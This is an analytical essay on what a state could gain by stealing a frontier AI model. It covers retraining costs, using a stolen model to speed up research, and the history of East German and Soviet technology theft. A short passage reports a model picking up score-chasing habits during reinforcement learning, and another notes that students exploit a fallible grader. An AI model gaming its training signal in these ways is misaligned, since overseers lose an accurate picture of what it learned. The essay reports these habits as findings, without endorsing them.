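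Suppose a ministry collects 10,000 example requests with good answers, each example 2,000 tokens long, and trains the model on them three times. That is 60 million tokens and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take 16 accelerators less than an hour by the rule and perhaps a day in practice. The labour costs more than the chips. Writing or checking 10,000 answers at 20 minutes each takes 3,300 hours, nearly two years of one person's working time.

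Fine-tuning can make the model follow the ministry's formats, use its vocabulary, stop refusing certain requests or handle a narrow task more reliably. It is much less suited to teaching a large body of new knowledge. Because the model learns to imitate the examples, a frontier model's answers will get worse if hurried officials write examples that are worse than what it could already produce. A small, repetitive dataset can also make it apply the new style where it doesn't belong.

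### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids the imitation problem because the model learns from its own attempts. Composer 2's training used a typical method. The model tries the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

The algorithm makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

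This makes hard problems expensive. When the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *K* independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With 16 attempts per group and a success rate of 30%, nearly every group is useful. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups are, and the computing used on the other 85% does not help the model learn to solve the problem. A stolen frontier model has an advantage over a weaker one here because it solves hard problems on its own more often, which gives it more successes to learn from.

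The training rule leaves out the computation needed to generate the tokens the model trains on. Generation adds two operations per active weight to the rule's six, or a third more. It adds more than a third to chip time, because chips generating text spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If eight accelerators together generate 50 tokens a second for each of ten agents, using a model with 50 billion active weights, they do about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is under 2% of what the same chips would do in training at the rate assumed above. A team can narrow this gap, but not close it, by processing many more attempts together and accepting slower generation.

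Time is another constraint. An attempt of 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes 17 minutes, and extra chips can't avoid this wait because the model generates tokens in order. Waiting for each batch to finish before updating the weights would make a thousand updates take almost 12 days, even with unlimited hardware. The Cursor team therefore ran generation and training at the same time on separate clusters, and sent out new weights while attempts were still under way. This keeps the chips busy, but parts of each attempt then come from slightly outdated weights, which can make training unstable.

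Each attempt also needs a computing environment to run in. Cursor gave each one its own small virtual computer with a code project on it, and managed hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster. It also needed a very large supply of problems, because it never used the same one twice. A thief would have to build its own environments and supply of problems.

When this kind of training fails, the usual cause is bad scoring, because the model learns whatever earns points. During training, Composer 2 began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's staff watched for such habits and added penalties for them as they appeared. An inexperienced team might notice only that the score was rising and miss these habits.

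Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. If the second view is right, training raises the model's average score but hardly changes the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Cursor reported that both measures rose for Composer 2 on the company's own tests. The dispute matters to a thief who wants the stolen model to do things it currently can't do even after many attempts.

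DeepSeek's V4 Flash shows how much repeated post-training can improve a model without making it larger. Between the April preview and the July version, its Terminal-Bench score rose from 61.8% to 82.7%, and its score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, rose from 38.7% to 76.7%. It gained only three points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so the training apparently improved its ability to carry out tasks much more than its knowledge of subjects. The new Flash also beat the preview of the larger V4 Pro on every test the model card lists. But DeepSeek had built the model, and it had the original training data, the environments and the staff who had done the original post-training.

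### Continued pretraining and the loss of old skills

To teach a model a whole field, a team has to resume pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens. A state might use its technical archives, text in its own language or a huge collection of code. The nine-day example shows that many governments could manage the computing. They may still be unable to assemble the data, because a trillion tokens is more text than most archives contain, and someone has to clean it.

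Cursor spent most of this phase on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter time on texts of up to 256,000, and finished with a little fine-tuning on coding tasks. It had tested the idea on a small Qwen model by giving three copies different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then putting each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher scores after reinforcement learning. Rush's summary for Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, presents this as one of the main findings. A thief could run the same kind of trial on a small open-weight model before risking a month of computing on the large one.

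The main danger is that the model forgets. Training shifts the weights to reduce the error on the new text, and nothing in that calculation protects what the same weights did before. A model that reads only code for a trillion tokens may get worse at law or chemistry. Developers prevent this by mixing old material with the new:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on new text + α × loss on old text

A thief has to guess both the original training data and the proportions. The guess is likely to be least accurate for the specially written data behind the model's rarest skills, which are also the skills a team is least likely to test for.

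The team that stole the model can use the original weights to help preserve the model's existing abilities during further training. For a sample of ordinary prompts, the team calculates the probabilities that the original model assigns to each next token and penalizes the new version for departing from them. This takes an additional pass through the original model, which adds about a third to the computing for those prompts. The method preserves only the abilities that the prompts cover, so the team still needs a good idea of what the model can do.

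Most stolen models will also have been through post-training. Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens of raw text weakens the abilities gained in post-training, such as following instructions and using tools. The team then has to restore them with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the whole process rarely finishes in nine days.

Cursor managed without Moonshot's data partly because it wanted only a programming model. Its report gives results only for programming tests, which don't show what abilities Composer 2 lost outside programming.

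### What Cursor spent and gained

The technical report names 54 contributors. It doesn't give the total amount of computing, but later figures allow an estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, says Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Build Fast with AI, another commercial blog, describes a chart that Cursor published in May 2026 with its next model, Composer 2.5. The chart attributes 7.5% of the model's computing to Kimi K2, 7.5% to Moonshot's work on K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. If the 7.5% for K2 corresponds to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, Cursor's share was about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

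Digital Applied also reports that the base model accounted for one quarter of the compute and the training on top of it for three quarters. If this refers to Composer 2, Cursor's further training used about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Training | Operations | Days on 1,000 accelerators | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 60 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | under a minute | $25 |
| Continued pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 9 | $0.4 million |
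| Full pretraining, 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | 260 | $12.5 million |
| Cursor's work on Composer 2 (estimate) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 520 | $25 million |
| Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 (estimate) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 980 | $47 million |

The last two rows could be wrong by a factor of two or more, because nobody outside Cursor knows how it counted the computing for the model's own attempts. Cursor also used newer chips, which do several times as much work per day. Even so, Cursor seems to have spent several times as much computing on further training of a free model as Moonshot had spent on making it.

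Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, up from 47.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but less than one point higher than the score Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. Cursor built its benchmark from its engineers' work and trained the model in a copy of its product, so the largest gain partly reflects how well the model fits Cursor.

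Composer 2.5 added another 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual from the same base. According to The Decoder, it matched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on that test and on a newer version of Cursor's benchmark. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked it third on its index of coding agents. The base model, Kimi K2.5, had only reached the level of OpenAI's best model of June 2025 on Epoch AI's general index. In programming, further training therefore made up for roughly ten months of progress at the frontier. A state could hope for a similar gain in a field that matters to it, provided a computer can score the results.

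### Training a successor

At the top of the ladder, the team trains a new model and uses the stolen one as teacher and grader. The stolen model can filter pretraining text, write exercises, solve them and mark the new model's attempts. Because the team has its weights, it can also teach in more detail than a company that distils through a paid account. At each position it can compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

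loss = Σ p(teacher) × log[p(teacher) ÷ p(student)]

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gives the student 128,000 numbers to learn from instead of one token. DeepSeek did something related with its own models. According to NVIDIA's description of V4, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different fields and then merged their skills into one model by distillation, with the student learning from corrections to text it had written itself.

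The most practical use of a stolen model is as a teacher for training a smaller model, the student. Suppose a state short of chips trains a student with 5 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² operations. The teacher, with 50 billion active parameters, has to process the same text at two operations per active parameter for each token, which takes 2 × 10²³ operations, more than three quarters of the total. The whole job would take a thousand accelerators about a week. The student would need much less compute to run than the teacher, but it would also be less capable.

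Training on a teacher model's answers can only bring a student model up to the teacher's level. Making the student better than the teacher requires a signal that the teacher doesn't supply, such as a test that a program passes or fails, an experiment or a human expert's judgment. A model can be a useful grader because it can often judge an answer more reliably than it can write one, but a student trained hard against a fallible grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. The student may also pick up hidden faults from the teacher.

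The new model still needs a full pretraining run and all the experiments that precede one. Cursor's next step suggests that methods requiring less computing eventually stop being enough. The Decoder reports that the company is training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the computing at the Colossus 2 data centre. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, the training would occupy 100,000 of the accelerators assumed here for nearly four months.

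### How far an inexperienced team could go

A group of ten or twenty competent engineers who had never worked at a frontier developer could probably improve the harness and fine-tune the model within a few months of getting it to run. Good open-source software exists for both tasks. Mistakes would do little harm because the team could always go back to the original files.

The same group could probably also do small-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored automatically. A cyber unit could set up vulnerable programs on isolated machines and reward the model for breaking into them. Progress would be slower and less reliable than at a developer, but that may be enough for a state that needs one narrow skill. A nine-day continued pretraining run is also possible if the state has a thousand good accelerators and people who have run a cluster of that size. The greatest risk is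 that the run damages the model without the team noticing, so the team would need broad tests of the model's existing skills before starting.

Training on Cursor's scale requires much rarer skills, and some of the problems Cursor met show why. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, and tiny rounding differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can send a token to different experts. The trainer then learns from probabilities that the model never used. Cursor's engineers recorded which experts had handled each token and made the trainer reuse them. They also found that a standard 4-bit number format made reinforcement learning break down, and that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers caused the same failure after about a hundred steps. A newcomer would see only that training had collapsed, and there would be dozens of possible causes.

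A thief at this level would need specialists in distributed systems, low-level chip programming and reinforcement learning, people to build and check training environments, and experts in the fields the model is supposed to learn. It would also need thousands of accelerators beyond those that run the model for users. A domestic program needs the same people and chips, so a state that could assemble them would already have most of what it needs to develop its own models.

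Cursor had advantages that a thief couldn't get. It had trained two earlier Composer models. Fireworks AI hosted the model while it generated attempts at training tasks, an arrangement that Moonshot called an authorized commercial partnership in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor also worked with outside specialists on chip software, and it could see from its customers' everyday work which tasks were worth training on. A state that keeps its copy secret has few users to learn from and can't send the weights to an American hosting company.

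Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai before choosing it, and launched Composer 2 about two months after Moonshot released the weights. Any state with a comparable team could do the same openly. A stolen frontier model would give that team a better start, and Cursor's trial with the small Qwen model suggests that some of the advantage would survive later training. But the team would still have to do the rest of the work, and with a stolen model it would have to do so without outside help.

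## Using a stolen model to speed up domestic AI research

Training a successor to a stolen model takes specialists whom most outside states don't have. The best argument for theft is that a good enough model could do much of the specialists' work. The stolen copy would still become outdated, but the state could use it to design a better model, then use that one to design the next. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a GPT-8 in internal use that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier to leapfrog its rivals. He adds that a model without this ability may be less valuable to steal.

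The argument depends on the thief getting the same speedup from the model as its developer does. That is doubtful, because the pace of research also depends on the chips available for experiments.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) give the most detailed account of such a theft in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China gets only one American model. They describe much of it as guesswork. The two rivals are invented companies called OpenBrain, which leads in America, and DeepCent, which leads in China.

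In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one project around DeepCent. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. China steals the weights in February, when DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers get their mix of chips working efficiently, which takes about a month.

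By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies. OpenBrain has also tightened its security, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives each company's research multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up its algorithmic progress.

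| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's multiplier as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft takes place between the first two dates. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4, and OpenBrain's rises from 2 to 5 over the same months, so their ratio barely changes. Four months later, the ratio has halved. DeepCent would presumably have been further behind without Agent-2, but even in this story a single theft doesn't let it keep pace with OpenBrain for long. Other events also affect the figures. A spy passes OpenBrain's secrets to China until August, and Dean expects American cyberattacks to slow China's research by 40% by December.

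*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group later raised this estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they are combined. At 75% of the predicted pace, a model like Agent-2 would arrive around August 2027 instead of January.

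The group considers its forecast for China in mid-2026 mostly wrong. Its members, who say they aren't China experts, think they would have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects. They still find the 12% share of computing power reasonable, and the six-month lag is close to the seven months that Epoch AI's index suggests. These assessments support the scenario's general pace, but they can't confirm its predictions about the effects of a theft.

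### Labour and compute

A simple model shows why DeepCent fell behind again. AI research needs labour, meaning people or AI systems that think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results. It also needs research compute, the chips that run the experiments. Suppose that

research pace = √(labour × research compute)

Doubling either staff or research compute raises the pace of research by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. If the leader has one unit of each, its pace is 1. An outside state with an equally good staff but a tenth of the research compute has a pace of √(1 × 0.1), or about 0.32.

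Now suppose the leader builds an AI that multiplies its research labour by five. Its pace rises to √5, or 2.24. The outside state has no such AI, so its pace stays the same and is now only 0.14 of the leader's. If it steals the AI, its labour also grows fivefold and its pace rises to √(5 × 0.1), or 0.71. That is more than twice its old pace, but only 0.32 of the leader's new one, because the theft closes the gap in labour but not the gap in compute.

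In the model, multiplying labour by five with a fixed number of chips speeds up research only 2.24-fold. To reach a research multiplier of five, Banerjee's hypothetical GPT-8 would have to multiply labour by 25.

A fixed copy keeps the outside state at 0.32 only until the leader improves its own AI. Once the leader's labour multiplier reaches 25 while the outside state's stays at 5, the state falls back to 0.14. In the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the coding speedup minus one doubles every five months. If research labour followed the same trend, the leader would go from 5 to 25 in 13 months. The outside state would then need to develop a better model or steal another one.

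### If labour can't replace chips

The square root assumes that a laboratory can make up for missing chips fairly well with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula, a standard one in economics. With equal weights for the two inputs, it is

research pace = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

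The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the square root. At higher values, a large staff can mostly make up for missing chips by choosing and designing its experiments better. At σ = 0, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress, and more of the other adds nothing.

The next table shows the formula's results for the same outside state, with staff equal to the leader's, a tenth of the leader's research compute and an AI that multiplies labour by five. The three middle columns give the state's pace as a share of the leader's.

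| σ | Nobody has the AI | Only the leader has it | The outside state steals it | Effect of theft on the state's own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 4 times faster |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 2.2 times faster |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 8% faster |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

If labour can easily replace chips, the outside state gains a great deal from the theft and ends up closer to the leader than it was before either had the AI. With an elasticity of substitution between labour and chips of σ = 0.5, it gains almost nothing, because its researchers were already waiting for chips and the stolen AI adds more labour without adding chips.

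Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff, salaries, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries, and got σ = 2.58. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate puts the outside state in the top row of the table, and the second puts it in the bottom row.

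The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but a large change over the years could make both estimates wrong. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

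The lower estimate seems closer to the truth for a state that wants to improve on a stolen frontier model, because the state has to test at least some ideas on models of nearly that size. It could run many more experiments on smaller models that need a tenth of the compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been slower at smaller scales, at about 1.5-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold at frontier scale. An AI researcher might find excellent methods that help only in training runs too large for the state to carry out.

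Researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, which somewhat reduces the leader's advantage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this. If progress grew only with the square root of the research pace calculated above, the outside state would progress at 0.38 of the leader's rate without the stolen AI and 0.56 with it, instead of 0.14 and 0.32. Theft would still speed up the state's progress, but by a smaller factor.

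### AI researchers use chips too

The stolen AI runs on the same kind of chips as the experiments, and an outside state has few of them. The calculations so far have ignored this. With the square-root model, the stolen AI still speeds up research as long as running it takes less than 80% of the state's research chips, because labour grows fivefold while the compute left for experiments falls by less than a factor of five. At σ = 0.5, the limit is only 7%. Above that, the state would make faster progress by switching the stolen AI off and using the chips for experiments.

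The amount of labour also depends on how many copies of the model are running. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2. An outside state with a tenth of the compute would need 60% of it to run the same number. The following results use the square-root model. They assume that the leader gets its fivefold labour from 6% of its compute and that each copy adds the same amount of labour.

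| Share of the outside state's chips that run the stolen AI | Labour multiplier | Pace as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.15 |
| 6% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 42% (the best choice) | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 5 | 0.21 |

The state can reach at most 0.22, so theft recovers less than half of what the state lost when the leader got its AI. This assumes that every copy is equally useful, which is probably too simple. If the first few thousand copies produce most of the value, a state with few chips loses less.

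Developers don't publish how much computing their AI researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it, apart from OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent made one call a minute, day and night, with as much text as in NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would need 9,000 to 15,000 Huawei chips, which is most of the 16,000 allocated to DeepSeek. The number needed could be as low as a ninth of this estimate if rereading cached text takes almost no computing.

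The stolen model can also reduce the number of chips the state needs. Optimizing software is one of the tasks AI agents do best, because a computer can measure the result immediately, and a state that runs a foreign model on unfamiliar chips has a lot of software to optimize. In *AI 2027*, this is the first thing DeepCent uses Agent-2 for. If the state doubled the useful work it got from each chip while the leader had nothing left to gain, its pace with the stolen AI would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 of the leader's, ignoring the resources needed to run the AI. But such a doubling can happen only once, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, if kernels reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, further research can at most double it. They expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress jumps and then stalls at whatever the AI can't improve.

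### How much AI speeds up research today

Current models probably multiply research labour by less than five. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index measuring the share of its AI research and development done by its model Claude. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4, the AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (the AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic designed the index and based it on internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't check it.

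The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. The actual speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest. But the slowest steps limit the speedup, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress.

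Estimates of the speedup vary widely. In April, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a factor of 1.4 to 2. Both figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A METR study that measured the effect found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo weighed these and other results and estimated a factor of 2 for coding. Coding is only part of research, so the multiplier for all research labour is probably lower.

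The models' scientific judgement is harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but do badly at complex debugging. An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less encouraging. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, but they suggest that a state without experienced researchers couldn't yet rely on a stolen model in their place, and might not notice when the model's conclusions were wrong.

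Open-weight models speed up research too. If the 16-point rise on Epoch AI's index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 quadrupled productivity, then an open-weight model 8 points behind the stolen one gives about half as large a multiplier. If the stolen model multiplies labour by 5, the open-weight model multiplies it by 2.5, and the outside state could reach 0.22 of the leader's pace without stealing anything. Theft would make its research another 41% faster. If productivity only doubled over those 16 points, theft would add 19%. The gain could be much larger if the state stole a research model that the developer had not released.

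### Whether the program would keep moving

The strongest version of the argument for theft is that each model speeds up work on the next, so that even a modest initial gain might grow. Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI progress would accelerate on its own, without more staff or chips. In their model this requires

return to research × gain in research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in efficiency > 1

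The first factor is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4%.

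By this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A state with a fixed number of staff and chips would advance faster for a while after the theft, then slow down as the remaining improvements became harder to find. The leading developers have kept up their pace partly by adding chips, and the total computing power of such chips worldwide grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out that AI progress will soon start accelerating on its own.

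Even then, a stolen copy might not start the same process elsewhere. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, that exceeds one when improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. In this framework, the threshold depends on the whole development process, including how long each cycle takes and how much of each improvement reaches the next model, rather than on a particular level of capability. A thief gets the developer's model but has to build its own development process, probably with slower cycles.

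A shortage of chips can weaken the feedback further. In the square-root model, 1% more labour makes research 0.5% faster for everyone. At σ = 0.5, before either side has the AI, the same 1% makes the leader's research 0.5% faster but the outside state's only 0.09% faster, because the state has so few chips per researcher. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic may not apply to a state with far fewer chips. If labour can't easily replace chips, AI progress could begin to accelerate on its own at the leading developer while progress in a state with the same model and a tenth of the compute kept slowing.

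## What earlier states gained by stealing technology

No state is known to have used a stolen frontier model, so evidence on how theft affects a country's own industry has to come from older technologies. East Germany and the Soviet Union stole Western designs, documents and machines for decades, and archives opened since then show much of what they obtained and what happened to it.

### East Germany's informants

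East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in the West, partly to get around an embargo on advanced technology. The Stasi's register of the technical material they delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the register to estimate how espionage affected East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

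The register lists 189,725 items from almost 3,000 informants. Stasi evaluators tagged the items with keywords, and the two economists used these to match about 150,000 of them to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics. They then calculated each sector's productivity in both Germanies, meaning the output it got from a given amount of capital and labour:

productivity = output ÷ (capital^0.33 × labour^0.67)

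An early draft of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2016), explains the next step in detail. For each sector, the economists compared the number of items that arrived over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the following three. They allowed for patenting, for the size of the gap at the start, and for lasting differences between sectors and between years. The result was

change in gap = −0.047 × items received per million euros of output

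where the gap is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. If a sector received 1.4 more items per million euros than usual (one standard deviation), its gap narrowed by 6.6 percentage points relative to what it would otherwise have been.

The simple comparison could be misleading if the Stasi sent informants to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. The economists therefore repeated the calculation using only informants who were already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed with later trends in mind. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped delivering, for instance because they retired or were close to exposure. Both checks gave larger effects than the simple comparison.

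Glitz and Meyersson estimate in their published article that, without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 draft puts West German productivity in 1989 at 2.89 times the East German level, so the ratio was about 35%. Without espionage, a ratio 13.3% lower would have been about 30%. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. The 2017 draft's figure implies a ratio only about 2% lower, while *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) cites the published article for a productivity gain of 9.5%. Even on the highest estimate, East Germany was still far behind after two decades of very successful spying.

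A small number of items produced most of the gain. From 1980 the Stasi graded incoming material from one (very valuable) to five (worthless), and only 2.8% of graded items got the top mark. In the 2016 draft, a top-graded item had about 60 to 85 times the effect of an average one. The grades were a rough guide at best, because items in the second-best grade had no measurable effect and some poorly graded items did. But most of the 8,600 deliveries a year were plausibly of little use.

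Sectors that were already close to the West German level benefited most. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each item narrowed it about twelve times as much as in the quarter with the largest. Ordinary research, by contrast, tends to bring bigger gains to industries that are further behind. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use technology acquired from others. East Germany had plenty overall. Hünermund and Hipp note that it employed a larger share of research staff than West Germany and had higher average levels of education. But a stolen process for making a plastic is much more useful to a chemical plant that already makes something similar than to one that would have to replace half its equipment first.

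The Stasi nevertheless put its greatest effort into electronics, where East Germany was far behind. According to estimates in the 2017 draft, productivity in that sector was 5.2 times as high in West Germany as in East Germany in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as high without espionage. Each stolen item helped little, but the Stasi collected so many that together they kept the industry from falling much further behind.

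### Whether theft replaced research

When more stolen material arrived in a sector, its East German companies applied for fewer patents over the next three years. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2016 draft, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output was associated with 0.14 fewer patent applications per million euros, compared with an average of 0.31. They wrote in the draft's abstract that espionage "crowded out standard overt R&D". They left this out of the published abstract, but still write in the article's introduction that espionage tended to crowd out investment in open research.

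Patents are an imperfect measure of research. An engineer who spends a year taking apart a Western machine has done research of a kind, but can't patent the result because it isn't new. The fall in patents therefore probably overstates the fall in research, but it does show that engineers were doing less original work. That could weaken a country's absorptive capacity, because people learn to understand others' inventions largely by trying to make their own.

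Evidence from after reunification is more favourable to theft. Hünermund and Hipp traced 25,218 East German inventors who were active in 1989 and 1990. Those in fields where the Stasi had acquired a lot of Western knowledge were more likely to go on patenting in reunified Germany. Most of their old employers had closed or changed completely, so whatever they had learned from stolen material stayed with them and was useful elsewhere.

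Kristie Macrakis, a historian who spent more than a decade on the Stasi's databases, considers the program ultimately a failure. She argues that the secrecy high-tech espionage requires conflicts with the openness science needs, and that East Germany could have put the money it spent on stealing technology into developing its own. In the 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson write that the program "can by all means be viewed as a success". The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree on what counts as success. Georgia Tech, where Macrakis taught, quotes her as saying that the economists had "basically quantified" what she had already found by other means. In a report from the journal *Science*, reproduced by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" but says it is not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

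East Germany wanted to become a world leader in computers. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, which had a Stasi office on its premises, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a sample and manufacturing information in 1988. East Germany presented its own version that year but never got beyond small-scale production.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

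The Soviet Union had a similar problem with a whole line of computers. In the 1960s its planners wanted a family of machines that could all run the same programs, like IBM's new System/360. In 1969 the Soviet Union and five allies, including East Germany, agreed to base their machines on IBM's design in a project called Ryad.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reported that Soviet agents had secretly acquired an unknown number of IBM System/360 machines, and that East Germany had obtained one, or the main parts of one. Soviet engineers copied mainly the architecture and designed their Ryad computers around their own components. The East Germans also tried to copy the physical parts. They dismantled their IBM, measured it and analysed the circuits, and needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach a production-ready prototype. The CIA's *Use of Western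 Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that IBM's documents, some of them openly available, had helped the designers more than the IBM machines had.

From 1971 to 1975 the allies built about 1,700 Ryads. A Soviet planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000, so output was between 10% and 15% of what the planners seem to have expected. The machines also fell short of their specifications, as the CIA's figures for three models with IBM architecture show:

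| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 (Soviet) | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 (Soviet) | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 (East German) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

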